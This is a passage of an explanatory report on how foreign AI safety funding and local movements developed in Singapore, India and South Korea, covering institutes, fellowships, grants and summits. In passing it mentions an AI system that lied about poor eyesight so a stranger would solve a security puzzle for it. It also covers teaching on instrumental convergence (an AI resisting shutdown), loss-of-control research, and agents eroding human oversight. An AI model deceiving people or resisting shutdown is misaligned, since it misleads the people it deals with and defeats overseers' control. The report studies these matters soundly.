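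Much of the hub's work now concerns possible agreements between governments. It built a portable device to demonstrate inference verification, which lets an outsider check what a computer running an AI model is doing. Countries that do not trust each other would need something like this to enforce a treaty on AI. The hub has shown the device to officials and AI company employees from the United States, China, Europe and Singapore. It also tested a leading Chinese model for dangerous behaviour, and says no independent group had done this comprehensively before. Singapore is useful for this kind of work chiefly because people from rival countries are willing to visit. A grant to the hub may therefore count as funding for Asia without being spent on changing opinion in Singapore.

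In September 2026 the hub began its first residential research fellowship, which lasts until early December. According to SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship* (2026), the programme offers fellows S$5,000 a month, housing and travel, and each project up to US$30,000 of computing power. The mentors come from Oxford, NUS, two leading Chinese universities (Tsinghua and Fudan) and several AI safety organisations. The topics include loss of control, the part of the extinction argument that researchers can most readily study. Fellows move to Singapore for the programme, so it will probably bring in more people who are already concerned about extinction than it persuades locally.

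SASH reports up to 6,000 applicants for a single cohort of its programmes, but that number is a poor measure of worry about AI. A free place, a stipend and a line on a CV would attract many applicants who had never thought about extinction. Chris Leong, commenting on another Singapore course, warned that many people would love a free machine-learning bootcamp and that interest in safety was still rare.

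### A public grant to the volunteers

Government money also went to people in the movement, as the course Leong was discussing shows. Jonathan Ng, a research engineer and MATS graduate, had run AI safety fellowships at NUS and Nanyang Technological University (NTU), each with three student organisers and eight fellows per cohort. According to Manifund's *Research Engineering Camp for Alignment Practitioners (RECAP)* (2025), Ng had received about S$30,000 (US$23,000) from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, a government body, for programmes for students at the two universities. He and his colleagues planned a four-week bootcamp for 12 people at the hub's premises in June 2025, and asked donors for a further US$15,304. The institute was already covering the project director's salary. One other organiser worked for the institute as a research engineer, and another was on the core team of the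 effective altruism group at NUS.

In their proposal, the organisers explained their hurry by calling the bootcamp a "credibility play". They hoped that early successes would shift the Overton window, the range of views that people treat as respectable, and win lasting support from government agencies. They feared that if the bootcamp failed, Singapore's institutions would conclude that alignment was unserious. This is direct evidence that people close to the movement were trying to change official attitudes, but the institute they wanted to win over already existed and had paid them before they asked Manifund's donors for money.

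Ryan Kidd of MATS noticed that parts of Ng's application, including a sentence about "preventing the most harmful impacts of AI", came from that of TARA, a training programme with its own Tokyo branch. Ng admitted this, apologised to TARA's organiser and renamed his bootcamp, which had been called STARA. Applicants commonly copy successful applications, so the wording of grant proposals is an unreliable guide to what people in a given city believe. The copied sentence is not good evidence of Singaporean concern about catastrophe.

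The hub also shared premises with Lorong AI, a co-working centre where a government team runs talks, dinners and hackathons. A job advertisement on Careers@Gov, the state's recruitment site, describes the centre as the spiritual home of Singapore's AI community. Officials could walk into the hub's events, and the hub's members could meet officials without an appointment. Koskinen's volunteers in Tokyo have sought this kind of access to their government's institute without success.

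### FAR.AI's first office abroad

FAR.AI, a Californian non-profit that received about $29 million from Open Philanthropy in 2025, announced its first office outside the United States, in Singapore, on 30 July 2026. *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026) lists the office's aims as deeper research collaboration, more events and new partnerships across the Asia-Pacific region. FAR.AI's chief growth officer, Edward Yee, praised Singapore's technical ambition, strong institutions and commitment to responsible AI.

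FAR.AI was already working with the state before it opened the office. It had written a discussion paper on securing AI agents with the Cyber Security Agency, and the two presented it at a conference in Singapore in 2025. It also had research ties with Mohan Kankanhalli's group at NUS and had held joint events with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the media and promotes the digital economy. FAR.AI and IMDA were now testing how persuasive chatbots can be and what this could mean for vulnerable users. Officials from both agencies gave warm quotes for the announcement.

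None of this shows that the government paid for FAR.AI's office. The announcement mentions partnerships but no subsidy. The Economic Development Board, which tries to attract foreign investors, put the announcement on its website, but it also published OpenAI's announcement that it was coming to Singapore, so many newcomers get this kind of publicity. FAR.AI may have had free advice or help with visas, as foreign firms often do. On the available evidence, private donors paid for the organisation, and the state offered it partners, data and publicity.

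FAR.AI called the office its "Asia Center of Excellence", a phrase with a local meaning. The Singapore government's *NAIS update*, a revision of the national AI strategy, reports that more than 70 leading companies, including Oracle and the ride-hailing firm Grab, have set up AI centres of excellence in Singapore. FAR.AI raises money from people worried about catastrophe, but here it described itself in the vocabulary of an economic development plan. It seems to have adopted its host's language, much as applicants adopt the language of their funders.

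### What the government had already done

Singapore had an official position on AI before any of these groups arrived. In 2019 it published its first national AI strategy and the first edition of its Model AI Governance Framework, according to RVO (2026), the Dutch government's enterprise agency. The framework gives companies voluntary guidance on matters such as explaining automated decisions and keeping people involved in them. A second edition followed in 2020 and a version for generative AI in 2024. In January 2026 IMDA launched a version for AI agents at the World Economic Forum. More than 60 organisations, including Amazon's cloud business, Google and the Singaporean bank DBS, later contributed to a revision, according to Entarabi's *OpenAI Opens Its First Applied AI Lab Outside the US in Singapore*. The revision covers systems in which several agents interact, and people's tendency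 to trust a machine's output too readily.

The first large sum of public money arrived in October 2022. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* describes a $50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation, a government funder, to the Digital Trust Centre at NTU. The figure is probably in Singapore dollars, which would make the grant worth about US$35 million, roughly a hundred times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the hub. The grant began two months before ChatGPT came out, so it was not a response to the chatbot or to the public alarm that followed.

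But the grant was originally for "trust technologies", including ways for businesses to share data safely, and not for AI safety in the sense that effective altruists use. It came from a domestic programme about trust in the digital economy, and the centre aimed to train 100 researchers. The government designated the centre as the country's AI safety institute in 2024, after Britain, the United States and Japan had set up theirs. The "AI safety" label therefore followed a change among governments, and the common-cause account fits it better than either of the others.

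The Singapore AI Safety Institute does the technical work, and IMDA sets policy and represents it abroad. The institute tests for failures that appear only outside English, such as safety measures that work less well in minority languages. It translated safety tests with Japan's institute, checked with Canada's whether AI models grade other models consistently across languages, and studied with Korea's whether AI agents leak private data during routine office tasks. Separate studies cover emotional dependence on chatbots and the loss of mental skills that people hand over to machines. In 2026 the institute brought together participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries to try to make AI applications reveal private data, and found that protection varied by language.

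These are mostly responsible-AI subjects. The institute also says it studies how "agentic behaviours emerge and scale" as systems become more autonomous and goal-directed, which is close to what a researcher worried about loss of control would study. But it doesn't mention extinction or loss of control when describing itself, and it justifies its work by the need for safe, reliable and trustworthy AI.

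The government kept working on AI safety when others were losing interest. At the Paris summit of February 2025, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced three initiatives on AI safety. *Singapore announces new AI safety initiatives* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2025) describes one of them, a pilot that pairs companies using generative AI with specialists who test it. That May, *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) found safety and reliability still prominent at the country's main technology summit, while attention elsewhere swung between opportunity and risk. If official concern had merely followed the news, it should have weakened around then.

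### The Singapore Consensus

The government's most ambitious step was hosting a scientific meeting in April 2025, the Singapore Conference on AI's International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research problems that participants from rival countries agreed were worth working on. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an account from the Singaporean side, reports that over 100 experts from 11 countries took part. Singapore published the results on a government website. It is unclear whether any foundation shared the cost, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list contains no grant for the conference.

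The government organised the exchange with help from Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and senior Chinese academics. Tegmark, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, and he has been one of the most outspoken scientists on extinction. FAR.AI lists the Consensus among its own publications, which suggests that its people contributed too. Donor-backed organisations therefore helped to shape the document, but as participants in a meeting that the government had chosen to hold.

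The abstract of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) shows how the host's purposes shaped the document. It defines "safe" as "trustworthy, reliable, and secure", and argues that trust lets people adopt AI with confidence and leaves the most room for innovation "while avoiding backlash". The word "backlash" suggests public rejection of AI rather than extinction. A government that wants its citizens and companies to use AI could endorse this abstract, as could an engineer unfamiliar with Bostrom's arguments about extinction.

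The research programme goes further than the abstract. It has three parts: assessing risks, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling systems once they are running. Control mostly has its engineering meaning of monitoring a system and stepping in when it goes wrong. But the Consensus also treats the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a research problem. It builds on the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, which includes loss of control among possible dangers and notes that experts disagree about how likely it is. The government therefore sponsored a document that takes up the core of the extinction argument as a problem of measurement, without asserting that the danger is large.

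This compromise suited both sides. Chinese and American scientists could sign a list of technical questions more easily than a declaration about human survival, and people such as Tegmark got loss of control onto an official agenda. But readers can't tell from the Consensus how many participants fear extinction, since somebody interested only in reliable chatbots could accept the same list. Other statements the participants have signed are better evidence of that.

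The government repeated the exercise in 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes the second Consensus as an update that covers the growth in misuse and accidents over the year, with a companion report on managing the risks of autonomous agents. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and the Safe AI Forum, which runs dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, held a discussion workshop on the first edition with the hub, supported by IMDA. In its invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, Concordia AI asked participants what was working and what was missing. A reading group affiliated with the hub also made the Consensus its core text.

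### Who moved first, and in whose words

| Date | Government | Local groups and foreign donors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | First national AI strategy and first governance framework | |
| October 2022 | Funding for the Digital Trust Centre begins | |
| November 2023 | | EA Singapore run by volunteers, with an AI safety interest group |
| 2024 | The centre becomes the national AI safety institute | |
| Early 2025 | Three safety initiatives announced in Paris | Singapore AI Safety Hub opens |
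| April 2025 | International scientific meeting that leads to the Consensus | |
| By June 2025 | The institute pays for student programmes | Organisers seek donors for a bootcamp |
| Later in 2025 | | Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends $336,000 for the hub |
| January 2026 | Governance framework for AI agents | The hub, newly a company, is expanding |
| July 2026 | | FAR.AI opens its office |

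State interest preceded foreign funding at every stage. The first framework came six years before the hub, and the safety institute was a year old when the Survival and Flourishing Fund made its recommendation. Foreign grants therefore cannot have created the policy. The dates alone do not rule out that grants shifted it towards more extreme dangers, because scientists and organisations with donor support were talking to officials throughout 2025 and 2026.

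Officials have begun to speak about a wider range of risks. During the 2026 budget debate, the government classed the most advanced models as high-risk, high-impact systems and said it would strengthen safeguards for them step by step, according to *Facilitating the Safe Adoption of AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann. In January 2026, IMDA supported a public event at which Concordia AI discussed biological misuse, deceptive behaviour and misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. IMDA also co-hosted a closed workshop for leading AI companies on safety protocols and crisis response. The workshop's organiser, AI Safety Connect, had involved a French safety centre and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

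The change cannot be credited only to the organisers of these events, because AI systems had also changed and Singaporean ministers were hearing about it from scientists in any case. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that at a panel in India on 20 February 2026, Bengio told Teo and other officials that agents able to work for long periods, use passwords and interact with one another were reducing human oversight. Teo replied on behalf of what she called a small state, in a region keen to adopt AI and only now becoming aware of how large the risks might be. Bengio's scientific standing does not depend on a grant in Singapore, and a minister who attended that summit would have heard the argument even if the hub had never opened.

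Teo's case for safety is largely economic. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) said that Singapore could not outspend the biggest investors in AI and would compete by offering an environment of trust. She also complained that people too often treat safety and innovation as opposites. For a small trading state, a reputation for careful rules could attract business, much as it has in banking. That motive would persist without foreign philanthropy, but it would weaken if careful rules began to drive AI companies away, and grants on the scale the hub has received could not make up for that.

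The grantees mostly use similar terms when they address a Singaporean audience. FAR.AI describes AI safety as "not only a theoretical concern but a practical challenge". The hub writes of "risks from frontier AI" and the need for East and West to cooperate, and names loss of control only in connection with its fellowship, which is aimed at specialists. None of these documents uses the word extinction, though the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both groups, uses it freely.

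That difference may arise because the groups hold the donors' view but soften it for officials who respond better to talk of trust. The bootcamp proposal's remarks about credibility give this reading some support. Alternatively, the staff may be more varied than the donors. More than 70 per cent of the hub's team had other careers before AI safety, and its advertisement for a head of operations lists an interest in the subject as a plus but does not require it.

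## India: courses, fellowships and a national summit

Some Indians knew the rationalists' arguments about AI long before Singapore had its hub or Tokyo had its study sessions. Ankur Pandey, a software founder, started one of India's first large communities of freethinkers and rationalists in 2010 and took part in a MIRI workshop in 2013, according to *AI Safety for Builders*, the Manifund page for a project he now helps run. MIRI's private donors may have helped pay for the workshop, but Open Philanthropy did not start its AI programme until at least two years later.

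### City groups and conferences

Bengaluru has one of India's oldest effective altruism groups, which has met since 2017, according to *Join us at EAGxIndia 2024 in Bengaluru on 19–20 October 2024* (2024). Readers of Slate Star Codex, a blog popular among rationalists, have met in the city since 2018. ACX Mumbai, named after the blog's successor, Astral Codex Ten, began meeting every second month in 2022. Delhi and Kolkata also have effective altruism groups.

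Students started some of the groups. Prabhat Soni founded EA IIIT Delhi, at an engineering university, and later co-organised EA India, the national group. Another founder of the Delhi group, Sunishka Sharma, says on its site that she joined the movement because of an interest in longtermism. The Centre for Effective Altruism supports the Kolkata group through a programme for volunteer organisers. In *Insights from a community builder in India*, the Kolkata organiser still asked for material help, and for training in every promising city, not only the best-known ones.

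The best figures for the whole country come from *Inside EA India*, which reports a survey by the organisers of the movement's 2025 conference in India. EA India's WhatsApp community had about 360 members in early 2026, and the organisers counted about 25 active organisations across all causes. They did not say how many organisers had a salary. Sixty people answered the survey, and 58.3 per cent wanted to hear about AI safety and governance, slightly more than wanted to hear about global health and development. The respondents already belonged to the movement, so the result is better evidence of what its Indian members read than of opinion in India as a whole.

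Local members organise the EAGx conferences with money from the Centre for Effective Altruism. India's first was in Jaipur in January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed. The organisers had hoped for nearly 300 people, but 163 came, about 70 per cent of them from India. The second was in Bengaluru in October 2024, and the third and fourth were in New Delhi in December 2025 and September 2026. The organisers of the third again hoped for 300 people, according to *EAGxIndia 2025* (2025). The Centre's coordinator explained that they chose Delhi partly because a large majority of attendees in Jaipur and Bengaluru had come from the Delhi area.

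The conferences probably cost more than any Indian AI safety grant of the time. According to *EAGxIndia 2026* (2026), the movement's conferences cost $500 to $2,000 per person, with EAGx events towards the lower end. At $500 per person, the 163-person conference in Jaipur would have cost about $80,000, more than eleven times what Open Philanthropy gave the Hyderabad course. These events covered AI alongside health, farm animals and careers. Because India restricts international payments, the 2026 organisers arranged domestic travel through an agent instead of reimbursing people.

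### The Hyderabad course

Open Philanthropy classed its $7,000 grant to the International Institute of Information Technology, Hyderabad, as support for the community working to reduce global catastrophic risks. Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, a computer scientist whose doctoral research was on phishing, taught the Hyderabad course. In July 2024 he and two professors from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras began teaching a course with almost the same title on NPTEL, a free online platform that universities across India use.

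The online version reached far more people than any effective altruism group in India. The course page for *Responsible & Safe AI Systems* (Kumaraguru, Ravindran and Rajkumar, 2024) lists 11,880 enrolled learners, of whom 5,114 registered for the optional exam. Many of the others may have dropped out. If everyone who registered for the exam paid the full fee of ₹1,000, it brought in about ₹5.1 million (roughly $60,000), more than eight times the grant. Open Philanthropy's grant was for the course in Hyderabad and may not have paid for any of the online version.

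The course's title suggests a responsible-AI framing, and most of the twelve weeks fit it. Students learned about bias, privacy, India's data protection law, and the use of AI in courts, hospitals and schools. But the first fortnight included "Rogue AGI" among the long-term risks. A later fortnight covered when AGI might arrive and instrumental convergence, the argument that a system with almost any goal has a reason to seek power and resist being switched off. This argument is central to the case for extinction risk, and thousands of Indian students probably first encountered it in this course.

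The grant could have influenced the syllabus, since the model courses in Open Philanthropy's call gave applicants a reason to include AGI. Kumaraguru may equally have planned to teach AGI anyway, since by 2024 it was hard to give a serious account of AI risk without it. A syllabus from before the application would help settle the question. The grant cost the funder little, and the IIT Madras professors had secure posts that did not depend on it.

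Students at IIT Delhi could take a course centred on AGI. AI Safety Fundamentals' *IIT Delhi AI Safety Careers Fellowship* describes weekly reading groups based on the curriculum of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI Safety Fundamentals. The first week covered AGI, the second covered instrumental convergence, and the last included career advice. BlueDot's material was free for the students, and the grants that funded it went to Britain.

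### Impact Academy's programmes

Impact Academy, the training organisation that later received a grant on behalf of the Singapore hub, did more than any other foreign organisation to recruit Indians into AI safety. It first ran Future Academy, a general programme in India that offered grants and mentoring for projects that would do good. EA Bangalore invited its team to a meetup. Impact Academy then set up Axiom Futures, an Indian initiative to find technically talented people and help them into AI safety careers.

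Axiom Futures ran two programmes in the summer of 2024. The first was an online course of eight to ten weeks. *Launching applications for AI Safety Careers Course India* (2024) invited students and young professionals from law, economics and policy as well as engineering, including Indians living abroad. The second was a two-month fellowship in which aspiring alignment researchers worked full-time on a project with a mentor from an established safety organisation. Fellows received a stipend, housing and office space in Bangalore, and a paid week in London.

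The money for this came through Impact Academy, which raises it from donors outside India, so a list of grants to Indian recipients would miss it. The donors' interest in Indian talent began slightly before these programmes. Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort* includes Ashley Lin, who worked on finding and training talented people around the world, with a focus on India and China. Her place was funded by the Atlas Fellowship, a scholarship for gifted teenagers that she had co-founded.

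These programmes looked for people who were already good at mathematics or programming and aimed to persuade them to change careers. Here grants clearly spread concern about extinction, though only among a few dozen fellows and an unknown number of course participants. The recruits had chosen to apply to something with "AI safety" in its name, so some probably knew the arguments already.

### Three requests for money

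Indian organisers have also asked for money themselves, on Manifund. Three of their projects show how uneven the results have been.

| Project | Sought | Received |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety workshops for schoolchildren | $149,824 | Funded, with support from AISTOF |
| AI Safety for Builders | $10,000 for a pilot | $10,000 |
| Fundamentals of Safe AI | $6,710 at least, $34,210 ideally | $0 |

The school workshops were the most ambitious. Aashka Patel, who works in education and AI literacy, had already run ten for more than 300 children in Gujarat, paying for the printing and food from her savings. Manifund's *Inspiring India's Middle-Schoolers to pursue AI Safety, Governance, and X-Risk Work* describes a plan for 50 workshops in ten cities, reaching 1,500 children of about 11 to 14. Patel first asked for $318,990, then cut the request by more than half, to about $100 a child. The AI Safety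 Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) and several individuals supported the project.

Patel wanted children to take the ideas home and change how their families think, as Indian school campaigns to save electricity had done. Few projects in Asia have so openly aimed to shift public opinion with a grant. The classes she planned were milder than the "x-risk" in the title suggested. Each session would end with an open problem, such as who controls an AI that is more capable than its designers, and a practical tip, such as how to spot a false answer from a chatbot. She intended to present AI safety to parents as a well-paid career.

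Her forecasts were weak. She assumed that 90 per cent of the children would join follow-up sessions and that 1 per cent of those would choose careers in AI safety, and she compared each of these recruits with Neel Nanda, a well-known researcher on the inner workings of AI models. Nanda replied that he did not follow the logic. Another commenter pointed out that wanting to hear more, entering the field and becoming a leading researcher are different things. Patel admitted that she had exaggerated and that her first ten workshops had produced little quantitative data. Stuart Russell of Berkeley commented in support, though his stated reason was that an AI system that harms people is a poor-quality one.

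Pandey asked for much less for his builders' fellowship. He and Soumya Jain, an AI governance researcher, planned to put 20 to 25 people in small online teams for four weeks to make tools for safety researchers. They recruited worldwide but made a particular effort in India. Half the budget was for computing and software, $2,000 was for the organisers' pay, and $1,000 was for accounting, payments and legal compliance. A new funder, grantmaking.ai, covered the whole budget. Pandey had been in the rationalist community for well over a decade by then, so his concern about AI long predated the grant.

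The project that raised nothing, Aditya Raj's *Fundamentals of Safe AI*, was the one closest to ordinary Indian students. It proposed a free ten-week course for more than 100 people, run by AI Safety India. Raj had founded an effective altruism group at the National Institute of Technology in Agartala, a small city in the far north-east, and taught its introductory course to two groups of 20. He and his colleagues had worked unpaid. Their smallest budget included subscriptions to two rival video-call services, at $1,500 each, which probably weakened their case. They also had no famous supporter and no history with the funders, and a volunteer in Agartala has fewer chances to gain either than one in Bangalore.

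### Money for responsible AI

An Indian academic interested in fairness, privacy or reliability has more institutions to turn to than one interested in extinction risk. Balaraman Ravindran, who taught the online course with Kumaraguru, heads the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, as well as the institute's Robert Bosch Centre and its Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI. Kumaraguru is an associate fellow of the responsible-AI centre. On the course page, the two listed Microsoft, Amazon and the Indian outsourcing firms TCS, Wipro and Infosys as employers likely to value the certificate, and no comparable list of Indian employers would exist for a certificate in extinction risk.

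The two networks are connected. The main speaker at AI Safety Community Events' *AI Safety Meet-Up India*, an online evening for people interested in BlueDot's courses, was Vibhav Mittal, a lawyer and fellow of the Madras centre. A grant to one network can therefore reach people in the other, but the responsible-AI network would continue without foreign longtermist funding because universities and companies pay its staff.

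In January 2025 the Indian government announced its own AI safety institute, planned as a network of universities and research organisations instead of one laboratory. Several other governments already had one, and a few small grants to teachers and students are a poor explanation for India's decision to follow them.

Foreign development agencies also spend on AI in India, mostly with similar aims. At the national summit in 2026, IDRC, Canada's agency for development research, publicised sessions on AI in local languages and on shared data. One session launched a Global South Network on AI Safety and Evaluation. "Safety" there is associated with inclusion and access, which is far from how the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses the word.

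### What the summit's official texts contained

According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 drew about 300,000 people and was more a trade show than a policy conference. The Indian government had redesigned the event around the spread of AI and its benefits for poorer countries.

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which 91 countries and international organisations endorsed, has passages on skills, energy, science, growth and access. Only one of its seven themes concerns risk. The declaration calls secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust" and recommends voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and policies that allow innovation. Its closest reference to catastrophe is that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". It does not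 mention extinction, loss of control or catastrophic harm.

The AI companies' promises were no broader. In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, they agreed to share evidence on how people use their systems and to test models better in languages that developers neglect. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, noted that the commitments omitted the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate governments against AI risks. The harms that the summit's working group on human capital warned of were lost jobs and a wider social divide, according to Gulf News' *Job threats, rogue bots*. The government also ran a pledge campaign, and its own magazine, New India Samachar (2026), reported that a world record 250,946 people promised in one day to use AI responsibly.

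Indian officials had probably chosen to leave extinction out of the summit declaration, because they had already heard the argument about it. In October 2025, four months before the summit, the electronics ministry gave official pre-summit status to a closed meeting in New Delhi on science, safety and society. Russell attended, and so did Ajay Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which organised it with two Indian think tanks. India wanted as many signatures as possible and delayed the declaration by a day to collect more, as Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported. The American delegation, which had refused to sign the previous year's statement, rejected global governance of AI. It might not have signed a declaration with a paragraph on extinction, so the text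 is a better guide to what many governments would accept than to what Indian officials privately believe.

Critics in India and abroad mostly wanted the declaration to be stronger on present harms. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports rights groups' fears for migrants, religious minorities and poor people, and adds that bias could do irreparable damage in a society divided by caste. Amnesty International had warned in 2024 that automated welfare systems in India could cut off people entitled to help. The technology lawyer Mishi Choudhary told Perrigo that she was still waiting for a discussion of lost jobs. These critics' concern about AI did not depend on longtermist funding, and they did not raise extinction.

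### Who brought up extinction in Delhi

In an interview at the summit, Stuart Russell compared governments that let companies race towards superhuman AI with people who allow Russian roulette, with everyone on earth as the target (Forster, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). He said he had come to Delhi to help each government understand the problem. Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report. Delhi's traffic kept Bengio from one event at the Canadian embassy, so he spoke to the audience over a blurry video link (Nolan 2026, *Inside India's AI Impact Summit*).

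Company heads also spoke of extreme change. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the summit that early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away and warned that it could lead to a worldwide totalitarian regime. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was possible within five years. The hall was more than half empty when they spoke because security staff had restricted entry at short notice. They were in Delhi mainly to sell AI and did not need philanthropic funding to attend.

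The host government left catastrophic risk off the summit's main agenda, but it was the main subject of a donor-funded side event. AI Safety Connect, which had also run a workshop in Singapore, brought about 250 officials, researchers and company staff to a hotel for panels on topics that included unacceptable AI risks. The summit itself drew roughly 1,200 times as many people. AI Safety Connect's event page lists four supporters: the Minderoo Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the Future of Life Institute and AISTOF. The donor Jaan Tallinn appeared on stage with Bengio. One of the founders, Cyrus Hodes, complained that the word safety "keeps missing from the title" of the summits, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Safety Connect summit in Delhi focuses on global cooperation, risks*.

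On 17 February a few members of the local safety community who were not on the programme held an informal gathering at their own expense. About 80 people registered and 30 to 40 came, and there were tables on threat models and on whether to pause AI development. The venue was too small, so the organisers put some people on a waiting list. A WhatsApp group for coordinating during the week reached about 180 members, and one man stood outside the summit to call for a halt to work on superintelligence. Many of these people had taken foreign-funded courses, so although they gathered without a grant, their views do not reliably show what Indians think without foreign money.

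Chinmay Pandya, pro vice chancellor of Dev Sanskriti Vishwavidyalaya, an Indian university, is a clearer case. At the summit, he repeated Geoffrey Hinton's warning of an existential threat and called AI humanity's last invention, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI moving faster than institutions poses existential threat* (2026). He got the idea from Hinton, and there is no sign that he had any link to the funders. His own examples were a Belgian who killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot, and an AI system that pretended to have poor eyesight so that a stranger would solve a security puzzle for it. He used them to argue for laws, regulators and digital literacy, and did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

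### Staying in India or leaving

The EA India survey is partial evidence on whether Indians who become worried about extinction can work on it at home. Of the 55 people who answered its question on major barriers, 54.5 per cent named a lack of jobs, fellowships and internships relevant to India, and 47.3 per cent named a lack of funding circles. The organisers concluded that interest in such careers was not leading to visible career changes. The question covered every cause, so some of those respondents wanted jobs in health or animal welfare.

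The funded programmes mostly lead to work abroad. *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* describes Impact Academy's later scheme, which pays for three to six months of in-person work at leading safety organisations, with a chance of a permanent job afterwards. Few such organisations have an office in India. Axiom Futures based its fellows in Bangalore, but they met likely employers during the paid week in London.

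Some careers span India and institutions abroad. Taufeeque, who graduated from IIT Bombay in 2022, combined a research job at FAR.AI with managing research for Axiom Futures. Two of Raj's advisers were doing doctorates, one at Harvard and the other at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Jain manages research for a programme in Cambridge, England, while helping to run the builders' fellowship. Remote work makes "leaving" hard to define, because someone can live in Bangalore and be paid from California.

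Koskinen's count of people who gave up on AI safety in Japan has no obvious Indian equivalent. The most useful data would be where Impact Academy's and BlueDot's Indian alumni live and who employs them, if the two organisations published it. Even that would be hard to interpret, because the 2024 careers course accepted Indians who had already emigrated. If most of the people trained do leave India, foreign grants would be increasing the number of Indians in AI safety but doing little to build the field in India.

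## South Korea: a government institute and a very small local movement

Only the organisers came to the first social event of South Korea's effective altruism group. India had hundreds of effective altruists by 2026, although South Korea is far richer and its government has been at least as active on AI.

### A Discord server and a handbook

In November 2023 the national group, EA South Korea, ran from a Discord server. Cuevas and colleagues name two active leaders in Seoul but give no membership figure. They describe two projects, a Korean translation of the movement's handbook, supported by Open Philanthropy, and help with setting up a Korean branch of the Against Malaria Foundation so that donors could get tax relief. Their survey mentions AI safety in its entries for Japan, Singapore, Indonesia, Taiwan and the Philippines, but not in the one for South Korea.

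The organisers were mostly passing through or busy with other things. Mike, an engineer who managed the translation, lived in Korea for two years and rates his Korean as elementary. He now lives in Massachusetts and hopes to work in AI governance. He reported the empty social event on the movement's online forum while asking the organisers in the Philippines for advice. The organisers there had received $2,400 from the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, and Mike planned to apply for similar support, so the Korean group was holding meetings before it had any such grant.

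Nelson, a British diplomat in Seoul, helps what he calls the "nascent" group in his spare time. He learned of the Against Malaria Foundation through GiveWell and gave to it for several years before he discovered the movement. In August 2023 he set up the charity's Korean branch. A discussion evening that January was about scope insensitivity, the failure to care in proportion to the number of people who need help. People who joined the group then would have heard about malaria nets well before they heard about superintelligence.

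If a grant spread concern about extinction in Korea, it most likely did so through the translated handbook, because the handbook has a chapter on risks from AI. Open Philanthropy names only individual contributors to the Korean version, and it is not clear how many Koreans have read it.

There is little sign that the movement has grown since. In December 2025 the EA Forum's directory of local groups, *All Groups*, had no entry for Korea. This is weak evidence by itself, because the directory also left out the national groups of Japan, Singapore and the Philippines. But it listed university groups in Singapore, Hong Kong, Vietnam, India and the Philippines, and AI safety groups at several American and European universities. Searches in English and Korean also found no AI safety student group at a Korean university, though they could have missed one that organises through a private chat. Rationalists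 in Seoul meet occasionally. *Seoul ACX Meetups Everywhere Fall 2025* (2025) invited readers of Astral Codex Ten to a brewery, with an English-speaking host who also welcomed Korean speakers.

Some researchers at Korean universities work on making AI safer. Seoul National University has a centre for trustworthy AI (CTAI), and CTAI's *Conferences* shows its three research groups, on fairness and safety, on transparency and explainability, and on robustness, security and privacy. Korean engineers also know the word "alignment", but mostly use it to mean training chatbots to respect human values and then testing them for toxicity, stereotypes and factual errors. A student can build a career in any of these areas without considering extinction.

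### What the funders paid for in Korea

Apart from the translation money, searches found no longtermist grant for AI to a Korean university, institute or group. These included web searches naming Korean universities and a check of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 88 recipients in 2025, none of which has a recognisably Korean name. The search did not cover the complete grant lists of Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund or the Future of Life Institute, so it could have missed a small award, such as one to a doctoral student. It could also have missed grants made through BlueDot or another intermediary.

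Open Philanthropy also funded work on other subjects in Korea. It recommended $510,000 over two years for Korean Advocates for Global Health to advocate better foreign aid policy. According to Open Philanthropy, it also split a $1 million grant with the Gates Foundation to the Albright Stonebridge Group, an American consultancy, for a coalition of Korean business leaders who would argue for more aid. Open Philanthropy's *AWARE — Pig Welfare Reforms (2024)* records about $301,500 for a Korean pig welfare group. Together with the $240,000 that the malaria charity's Korean branch received, the grants to Korean recipients come to about $1.05 million. That is roughly nine times what Korean would have received if the translation budget had been divided equally among its fifteen languages.

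Open Philanthropy's aid grants in Seoul make it less likely that political caution or a lack of local contacts explains the absence of AI money. The grants paid advocates to push for changes to the government's budget, which is among the most politically delicate things a foreign foundation can do, and Open Philanthropy evidently knew how to find and pay such advocates. Korea also matters to AI, since Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the specialised memory that advanced AI chips need. More likely, hardly anyone in Korea was applying and the funder's staff were not looking there.

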